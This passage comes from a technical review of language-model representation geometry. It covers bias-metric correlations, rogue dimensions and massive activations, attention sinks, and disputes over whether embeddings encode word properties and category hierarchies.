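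They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings for each condition and took the words for WEAT from the test data. For WinoBias, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs, and the pronouns "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her". The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, for precision, recall and a combination of the two.

| Extrinsic measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the standard lists |
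|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender gap | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, racial gap | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the correlation can be almost absent or very strong, depending on the choice of words. With the standard lists, Katô and Miyao didn't find even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had reported for word2vec.

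However, the design makes a high correlation more likely. Katô and Miyao used the matched words and their close neighbours both to alter the embeddings and to measure them. They moved words such as "physician" relative to "he", then checked whether the WEAT score and a coreference program's output both changed. For the comparison with the standard lists, they altered the embeddings with those lists, so the two columns differ in which words were moved as well as in which were measured. The result is good evidence that the position of job words affects how a program resolves pronouns, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings that nobody had altered in this way. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference programs did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on the combined score.

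Even with matched words, WEAT did not predict the results for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao tentatively suggest that this is because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech. WinoBias tests whether a program links one job to one pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A hate speech detector has to combine all the words of a tweet, and the angles between a few of them may have little effect on the result.

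### Tests on large language models

Large language models don't have one fixed vector per word beyond the input layer, and people mostly use them through prompts. Earlier results may therefore not apply to them, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the field and reports weak or negligible correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in studies that trained a model further for a task, but stronger ones in studies that used prompts or had the model write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to mismatched measures, as Katô and Miyao did. It applied the same metrics to the pre-trained model and to the task, and found that biases in the model can carry over to the task.

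Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, also compared models' associations with their decisions, but for social class instead of gender, and got a different result. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the elite. Eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, were first given only a surname and divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the name.

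The associations were often strong. Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in seven of the eight models, with a difference of 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also received more than equally unusual surnames without elite connotations, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. But elite surnames barely changed the models' decisions. In five models, including Gemini, their effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to show whether the effect was that small, and none showed a clear advantage for elite names.

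Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), but eight models are far too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation was 0.07. The applications also contained explicit evidence on which to base a score, which may have left little room for a surname to affect the score. Because Abdullah X measured the associations through the models' answers, the study compares two kinds of behaviour and doesn't test whether a direction in the hidden states would have predicted the decisions better.

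## A few oversized coordinates that distort similarity

Analogy tests and WEAT measure angles between static embeddings. When researchers measured the same angles between hidden states, almost any two words looked alike. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared random words in BERT, GPT-2 (an early text generator from OpenAI) and ELMo (an older network that is not a transformer). If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random words would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This crowding of vectors into a narrow cone is called anisotropy.

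Ethayarajh asked whether models keep a small set of vectors for a word like "bank", one per sense, or compute a new vector for every context. The main test was self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. The average cosine between random words was also high, so Ethayarajh subtracted it from each result.

Self-similarity fell from layer to layer, and in GPT-2's last layer it was barely higher than the similarity between random words. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce vectors specific to the context. "The", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity although they are hardly ambiguous, which suggested that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than how many senses it has. The models also seemed to differ, with words in the same sentence growing more alike in ELMo's upper layers, less alike in BERT's, and no more alike than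 random words in GPT-2. A single static vector per word appeared to explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The dot product in the cosine adds one term per coordinate, so one large term can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Suppose word vectors have 768 coordinates, as in the smaller version of BERT. Each word has +1 or −1 at random in the first 767 coordinates, and every word has 50 in the last. For two unrelated words, the random terms nearly cancel, and the last coordinate adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 to the dot product. The squared length of each vector is 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so the cosine is about 2,500 / 3,267, or 0.77. Without the last coordinate, it would be about 0.

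Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that real models resemble this example. They calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. They called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions, and other researchers call them outlier dimensions. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in the original cosines the cosines calculated without the largest coordinates explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, XLNet is another transformer from 2019, and GloVe is a set of static embeddings.

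| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without it | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
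| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The cosine similarity between words in that layer therefore depended almost entirely on coordinate 667.

Subtracting the average cosine between random words, as Ethayarajh did, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two occurrences of a word have a cosine of 0.4 in the 767 ordinary coordinates of the example. Including the shared coordinate raises their cosine to 0.86. Subtracting the random-word average of 0.77 leaves only 0.09, so a fairly stable word looks almost entirely dependent on context.

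The distortion is worse if the large coordinate varies between tokens. If it is 50 at ordinary tokens and 0 at full stops, two ordinary tokens have a cosine of about 0.77, while an ordinary token and a full stop have a cosine of about 0, so the measure mainly detects full stops. Timkey and van Schijndel found this kind of pattern in all four transformers, where the rogue dimensions responded especially strongly to full stops, the first position in the text, or both.

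The table also casts doubt on the 5% figure. For vectors of similar length, the first component's share in Ethayarajh's formula must be at least as large as their average cosine. In layer 11 of BERT, even random tokens have an average cosine of about 0.5, so a share below 5% is possible only if the calculation first subtracted each word's mean vector, as standard PCA does. That subtraction removes what a static embedding would capture.

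### What standardising restores

A simple repair is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has the same spread, so a rogue dimension counts as just one among 768. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in almost every layer of every model, except in the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, now matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did.

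They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest coordinates. In every layer, the average cosine between random tokens was now at most 0.25, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random tokens. Words in the same sentence grew more alike with depth in all four models, so one or a few coordinates had largely caused the apparent contrast between BERT and GPT-2. Hidden states do depend on context, as Ethayarajh claimed, but they lose much less of a word's identity than the original measurements suggested.

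The problem persists in some newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In ten of the models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. The most successful measure compared only the rank order of the coordinates, so a value of 50 had no more influence than any other top-ranked value. When Parupudi removed the directions with the most variance from these nine models, cosine improved and the advantage of the alternatives nearly vanished. Parupudi notes that this also removes whatever else those directions encode, so the test can't isolate the cause.

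Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also affect a model's predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its influence on the predictions was milder in BERT.

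Standardising also subtracts the mean vector, which some models rely on heavily. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, most units in the feed-forward layers are inactive most of the time. Tuomi (2026) found in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* that the mean direction keeps them inactive. Removing it at layer 10 increased the number of strongly active units about ninefold. Removing it at layer 6 changed the next-word probabilities about 70 times as much as an equally large change along a random direction. Subtracting the mean is reasonable for comparing words, but it may remove information that affects the model's output.

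### Massive activations and attention sinks

Rogue dimensions are coordinates that stand out across many tokens. Massive activations are individual values, often thousands of times larger than the median, that appear at only a few tokens and in a few coordinates. These tokens are usually the first in the text, but sometimes a full stop or line break. The two phenomena overlap. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

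The same tokens also tend to be attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the weight from many attention heads regardless of their meaning. Each head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go to some tokens even when none are relevant to that head.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two arise in Llama and Qwen, two families of open models:

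1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction s.
2. An early feed-forward layer computes roughly λ(s · h)² for a few coordinates, with a very large λ. Because of the square, a vector aligned with s gets enormous values and most others get almost nothing.
3. Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so the values persist until a layer near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign.
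4. In between, each layer normalises the vector before reading it. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,000 and the rest are about 1. After division by the root mean square, the large one is 64 and the rest are about 0.03. The layer receives almost the same vector whatever the first word was.
5. A constant input gives a constant key, and some heads learn queries that match it. Those heads then have a default place to put their weight.

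In the seven models that Sun and colleagues examined, at least 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first in the text, but rarely did so when placed later. These values therefore probably do not represent anything about the word itself. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mechanism in Qwen3-4B, where normalisation and the feed-forward step together produce the values abruptly at layer 7.

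The size of the values depends partly on weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight keeps growing only while other updates increase it by more than the decay shrinks it. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a model with 51 million parameters from a point near the peak. Typical activations at the sink token kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is now the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay roughly halves the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, switching off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made predictions slightly worse.

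Chance determines which coordinates become large. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. They also found that these coordinates stay large despite weight decay because the Adam optimiser rescales updates. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that Adam causes the extreme values in the residual stream.

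### Do models need massive activations?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are necessary or are by-products of the transformer's design. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting the largest few to zero makes a model's performance collapse. A trained model therefore depends on them, but one trained with a different design might not.

The effect of removing large coordinates also depends on what replaces their values. In Phi-2, Tuomi fixed the massive-activation coordinates at their average values instead of zeroing them. The average loss per word rose by 0.086, compared with 0.493 when Tuomi removed the mean direction at the same layer. The model evidently depends on those coordinates being large, but much less on any information carried by their variation. Removing one coordinate at a time can also understate their combined effect. When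 McClendon and colleagues removed a single large coordinate partway through Pythia-410m's training, attention to the sink fell by at most 0.015, but it fell by 0.08 when they removed the top three together.

Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with different designs, which is a better test of whether massive activations are necessary. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

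| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each number squashed separately instead of normalising the vector | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head, controlled by the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
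| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation nearly eliminates massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. Training only on positions with a long preceding text makes sinks rare, while the activations grow tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the standard design usually makes the two occur together, and that models can work without either. They measured quality only by perplexity, so the designs might still differ on other tasks.

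*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that these activations are functional. They might arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. To test this, Vemula built transformers with two streams. Layers can overwrite the first stream but can only add to the second, which alone determines the prediction. If holding both in one stream were the cause, the second stream should have no outliers.

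It did have an outlier coordinate. In a model with 290 million parameters, its largest coordinate was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer. That coordinate was also 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, while in the standard model it was about the same size at every token. Training included a light penalty for writing to the second stream, and when Vemula made this penalty six times stronger, the first-token ratio rose from 3.4 to 4.7. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier forms again wherever the model's output is read from.

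The outlier may simply have been copied from the first stream to the second. The second stream receives its content from the first through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and coordinate 22 is the largest in both. The layers also still normalise their input in the standard way, so Sun and colleagues' account would predict outliers here too. In a comparison model, normalising queries and keys reduced the ratio from 28.3 to 6.8 at a similar perplexity. Vemula acknowledges that the models were small, that each design was trained only once, and that the experiment can't show which function the outlier serves.

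Both groups think that sinks are useful. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that could reduce its output, sinks almost disappeared, which suggests that sinks normally serve the same purpose. Shi and colleagues consider sinks too rigid. They masked some of the coordinates that feed attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which weakened the sinks without removing them, and scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Most plausibly, attention heads need some way of contributing little, and the standard design provides it through an oversized coordinate, where another design could use a gate. The coordinate does not stand for a linguistic category on either view.

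### Does the spread of the vectors predict performance?

A few coordinates can thus determine how crowded the space looks, but some researchers think its overall shape is still related to behaviour. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define representation dispersion as the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of vectors, so it is high when anisotropy is low. They sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and divided them into groups. The groups that a model predicted better had more dispersed final-layer vectors. This held for several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and for encyclopedia, news and medical texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the relationship was absent in early layers and became stronger with depth.

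Li and colleagues also found that vectors were more dispersed for sets of questions the model answered more accurately. They compared sets of 100 benchmark questions, ranging from none answered correctly to all. They say dispersion can indicate relative difficulty but can't predict absolute accuracy. To choose among models, they added the distances between digits to the distances between digits and everyday words in the output embeddings. This sum ranked nine Qwen models in the same order as their scores on a mathematics test. They recommend it only as a rough filter within one model family.

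These results are correlations, but one experiment changed the dispersion directly. Li and colleagues added a term to GPT-2's training loss that pushes vectors apart. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 1 to 3 points lower than without the term. When the training text mixed Wikipedia and code, perplexity on the Wikipedia part was 12 to 26 points lower. This suggests that spreading the vectors can help, at least early in training, when perplexity on Wikipedia was still above 80. The dispersion measure uses raw cosines, so part of the relationship could also come from a few oversized coordinates. Repeating the analysis with standardised vectors would show how much.

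### Does the local shape reflect grammar?

Vectors with thousands of coordinates may vary in far fewer independent directions. Points on a curved sheet of paper have three coordinates, but near any one point they spread in only two independent directions. The number of independent directions near a point is its local intrinsic dimension.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) tested whether the grammar of a text predicts this number. They ran English excerpts of up to 100 tokens through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and represented each excerpt by the hidden state at its last token. For each excerpt, they found the 1,000 nearest vectors among 15,000 others and estimated the dimension of that neighbourhood. They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the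 estimate from 46 properties such as length, word frequency and the proportion of nouns.

| Model, middle layer | Variance explained by all 46 properties | Variance explained by the better set of 46 individual words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 32% |
| Apertus-8B | 44% | 26% |

Perplexity alone explained almost nothing in the same kind of model. But that result may understate how closely perplexity is related to local dimension, because their rank correlation was 0.37 in Pythia and 0.49 in Qwen.

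In early layers, the number of tokens in an excerpt was the best predictor of its local dimension. In middle layers, excerpts with many common nouns and long tokens tended to have a lower dimension, and those with many pronouns or explicit subjects tended to have a higher one. Domenichelli and colleagues associate the first type with technical prose and the second with narrative. They caution that grammatical properties are correlated with topic, genre and meaning, and that their controls only partly separate these. The estimates also depend on the choice of reference texts and on the size of the neighbourhood, which here contained a fifteenth of all the reference vectors. They don't treat a high dimension as a sign of linguistic complexity. The depth of the dependency tree and the length of its links were not among the predictors that repeatedly ranked highest, so we can learn little from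 local dimension about how the words of a sentence fit together.

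## Word properties and categories tested against random data

Crowding and dimension describe a cloud of vectors as a whole. Other researchers have looked in the cloud for the meanings of individual words, for example that a raven has feathers and is a kind of bird. Critics of two such claims objected that random data give much the same results. Both objections are partly right, and the control experiments show which parts of the original claims still hold.

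### Predicting the properties that people list

Feature norms are collections of properties that people associate with words. For the McRae norms, people listed 2,526 different properties for 541 concrete nouns, about 13 per noun, such as "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" for "raven". The Buchanan norms cover 4,436 words, including adjectives and verbs. A word's value for a property is zero if nobody listed it, as with "has fur" for "hammer", so nearly all values in both sets are zero. For the Binder norms, people instead rated 534 words on scales such as brightness and taste, so every word has a value on each of the 62 usable scales.

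Property inference means training a regression to predict these values from embeddings. When the regression works on new words, researchers have often concluded that the embeddings encode the properties. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this conclusion on BERT's static embeddings. Their main method, partial least squares regression, compresses each embedding's 768 numbers into a few (25 for the McRae norms) that vary together with the properties as closely as possible, then predicts every property from those few. They split the words into ten parts and predicted the properties of the words in each part with a regression trained on the other nine.

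For the two sparse norms, they took the ten properties with the highest predicted values for each word and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If h of the ten guesses are right and people listed m properties for the word, then

F1 = 2h / (10 + m)

For a noun with 13 listed properties, three correct guesses out of ten give a score of 6/23, or 0.26. The McRae result was 0.25, so about three guesses in ten were right. Earlier studies typically compressed the embeddings into 50 to 300 numbers. With 300, the score on the training nouns rose from 0.33 to 0.79, but the score on new nouns was 0.24, so the extra capacity only helped the regression memorise the training nouns.

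### How much shuffled properties explain

The usual baseline fills the whole table of norms with random numbers. It scores about 0.01, so almost any result looks impressive by comparison. Herasimchyk and colleagues added a harder baseline, which keeps the number of properties each word has but picks the properties at random. They also estimated a ceiling for each set of norms by using the norms to predict themselves.

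| Norms and measure | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling for shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

On the McRae norms, the shuffled properties get about one guess in ten right, compared with about three in ten for the real properties. The table therefore doesn't support the statement by Abdelhalim and colleagues, who report the same numbers in their 2026 paper, that the shuffled norms "reached nearly the same scores as the original system". The shuffled score is close to its own ceiling, but that ceiling is lower, and the real properties do better even as a share of the ceiling (93% against 77%).

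Random properties are unrelated to the embeddings, so the embeddings cannot help predict them for new words. A regression can still get some right by always guessing the most common properties. (The shuffling presumably kept some properties more common than others, because if all 2,526 were equally common, ten guesses would almost never include a correct one.) The shuffled score is therefore roughly what a regression would get without any information about the word. The remaining 0.15 is evidence that BERT's embeddings contain information about which properties go with which words.

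The score is lower on the Buchanan norms than on the McRae norms, but the ceiling is lower too, so the difference doesn't show that BERT captures the McRae properties better. The ceilings are low partly because 67% of the McRae properties belong to only one noun each. When that noun is in the test data, the training data contain no example of the property.

### Wrong categories and word lengths

In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues changed only the category labels in the McRae norms. "Raven" might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, while its other properties stayed the same. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23, a drop of about a quarter of a correct guess per noun. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the mapping is insensitive to what the properties mean.

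But category labels are only a few of a noun's properties. The regression always guesses ten properties, so when "bird" becomes unpredictable, another likely property such as "has wings" can take its place. The unchanged properties also still reflect the category, since most nouns with wings will be birds. The small drop shows that the overall score is a poor test of whether embeddings encode categories, but it doesn't show that they fail to encode them. Scoring the real labels separately from the other properties would test that directly.

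A high rank correlation on the Binder norms is not enough to show that embeddings encode meaning. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each human rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, so that "raven" scored 0 for "taste" and 1 for "bright". The predictions correlated with these meaningless values at 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the human ratings. The researchers suspect that the many tied ranks are responsible. Another likely reason is that scales with long names get high values for most words, so a regression can rank the scales fairly well without using the embedding.

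A different measure, neighbourhood accuracy, separates the human ratings from the nonsense data. It is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms that are also nearest to its predicted values. On the Binder norms it was 0.56 for the human ratings, 0.30 for the length differences and 0.19 for shuffled ratings. Abdelhalim and colleagues call the shuffled scores competitive, but they look like chance. Each test part contains about 53 words, and picking 10 of the other 52 at random gives 0.19. For the Buchanan norms, the same calculation gives 10/443, or 0.02, which matches the shuffled score. The real norms scored 0.18.

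Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the embeddings reproduce how similar words are to each other, but not necessarily their individual properties. This is a better objection than the one based on the shuffled scores. The regression can predict that a raven has feathers if the vector for "raven" is near those of other birds, even if no direction in the space stands for feathers. The gap of 0.15 may therefore reflect what kind of thing a word refers to, from which many properties follow. A test for a separate property would have to compare words that are otherwise alike, such as "gull" and "penguin" for "can fly". These experiments also use only BERT's input embeddings, so they can't show whether the model uses the information.

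### Concepts as directions and categories as solids

The second claim concerns the "is a" relation between specific and general concepts, which linguists call hyponymy. A dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The claim builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions, as the offset from "man" to "woman" might represent gender. (Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one direction.)

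Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for the last step of a model, where the dot product of the final hidden state with a word's unembedding vector g gives the word's score. Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log odds between two words y and z by

v · (g(y) − g(z))

A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. It shouldn't favour mammals over birds, for example, so it must be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "eagle".

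Angles in this space are partly a matter of choice, however, because one can stretch the space without changing the model's predictions. Park and colleagues choose what they call a causal inner product. This is a way of calculating dot products that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary freely, such as the gender of a word and the language it belongs to. They estimate it by whitening the original unembedding vectors γ:

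g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ))

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. After whitening, the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. For example, if the vocabulary consists of four words at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, and the cosine between the first two words falls from 0.8 to 0. Standardising would do the same here, but whitening also removes correlations between coordinates.

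Park and colleagues then proved what follows if perfect concept vectors exist. Every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector for "animal", which I'll write as ℓ(animal), and all other words must have a dot product of zero. Otherwise, making animals more likely would also favour some animals over others. It follows that

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a flat-sided shape called a polytope. Three categories give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron. Polytopes like these, with the fewest corners possible for their dimension, are called simplices.

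To test this, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the "is a" relation. They estimated a vector for each category in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,048-dimensional hidden states. The angles predicted to be right angles were close to 90 degrees, and results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar. Without whitening, the angles were no longer close to 90 degrees.

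They also report that adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, while the log odds between mammals and reptiles barely changed (−0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs). But the formula above gives these changes for any context, so one can calculate them without running the model. The result is the same geometry expressed as probabilities, so it is not independent evidence that the model uses that geometry.

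### Why made-up categories give the same shapes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these shapes arise almost everywhere. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories, each made up of around a hundred unrelated objects, and again found right angles and simplices. Random unembedding vectors from an untrained model formed the same shapes.

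High dimensions explain part of this. Take two random directions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. If that vector has length 1 and n coordinates, their squares add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

1/√n

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions, so they are often far from perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. Whitening brings real word vectors closer to perpendicular because it removes the directions in which they vary together.

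Random points form simplices even more easily. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 points can form a simplex, and random points almost always do. So the triangle formed by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish is not evidence that the model has learned anything about animals.

The right angle between a category and its subcategory needs a further explanation, because the two are not independent. Golechha and colleagues give an example with invented words. Suppose that the vectors of six tokens, a to f, have length 1 and are all at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues prescribe, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3, and the vector for "lant" is a. Then

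ℓ(blegg) · ℓ(lant) = 1/3

ℓ(blegg) · ℓ(blegg) = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3

so ℓ(blegg) is exactly perpendicular to ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg), although the categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c instead of the average, which gives −2 rather than 0, but their point holds with the correct scaling.) The cause is that every lant is also a blegg, so the larger average already contains the smaller category's token.

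Park and colleagues' plots of animals are also misleading because they show the same words that were used to determine the vectors. A vector with 2,048 adjustable numbers can give a hundred words almost any projections, so nonsense categories look just as tidy when plotted this way.

### The authors' reply

Park replied to an earlier version of the criticism, the post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, and agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The revised paper adds several baselines, some more informative than others.

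The first comparison replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and the difference child minus parent is then far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. But random parents would give a cosine far from zero even if the words had no meaning. If p and c are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71, because subtracting p adds a component pointing away from p.

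The second baseline keeps the WordNet lists but shuffles the vectors among the words, so every category becomes a random set of tokens while each subcategory remains a subset of its parent. The right angles reappeared, as expected from the blegg example. Park and colleagues prove this result in an appendix and accept that inclusion alone can produce the pattern.

They then broke the inclusion by estimating each vector from 70% of the category's words, chosen separately for each category. With shuffled vectors, the cosine now moved away from zero, to values around −0.2. A rough calculation with averages explains this figure. Only 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's, so the two dot products no longer cancel. If the parent has r times as many words as the child, the cosine is

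−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

which is −0.24 for r = 2. With the real vectors, however, the cosine stayed close to zero.

This is the control that matters, and it works because words in a real category have something in common, so their average hardly depends on which words are in the sample. Park and colleagues also estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the held-out 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 with real vectors and close to 0 with shuffled ones. Gemma's vectors therefore contain information about WordNet categories that extends to new words. The right angles and triangles in the paper's pictures are much weaker evidence of this.

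The two sides also disagreed about emotions. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* presents joy and sadness as perpendicular and objects that opposites should point in opposite directions. Park answered that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors. This is ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors are slightly alike, as one would expect if opposites tend to occur in similar contexts. But subtracting a sadness vector from a hidden state would still not be a reliable way to make a text joyful, which was the critics' practical worry.

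Park argued that the theory predicts not only a simplex but also that the words of each category gather at its corner. In Gemma they do so only approximately. A commenter on the post repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for the animals. The position of the corners may therefore carry information that the shape doesn't.

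*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that if two directions are perpendicular, a dot product with one is unaffected by any component along the other. This doesn't imply that the concepts they represent are logically unrelated, statistically independent in the text, or causally independent in the model.

### Hierarchies from word counts

If the categories are real, the next question is where their arrangement comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation similar to the one for parallel offsets. They assume that words occur together more often the fewer steps separate them in WordNet. In their data, a co-occurrence measure close to PMI fell roughly as

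f(d) = 1.97 e^(−1.24 d)

where d is the number of steps. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, by way of "animal", and f(2) is 0.17. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, and f(4) is only 0.01.

Word2vec's dot products approximate such a table, so its vectors should show the same pattern. For the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the sum of squares along the direction that separates the plants from the animals is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), or 2.11. Along the direction that separates "bird" from "fish", it is f(0) − f(2), or 1.80. The first is larger whenever f falls with distance, so principal component analysis finds the broad division before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for full binary trees, in which every category has exactly two subcategories down to the lowest level.

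They tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, the main directions matched the predicted ones substantially better than they did after the words were shuffled. They then repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors built entirely from the formula for f(d). The difference between the child and parent vectors was again almost perpendicular to the parent vector, but not when the parents were shuffled.

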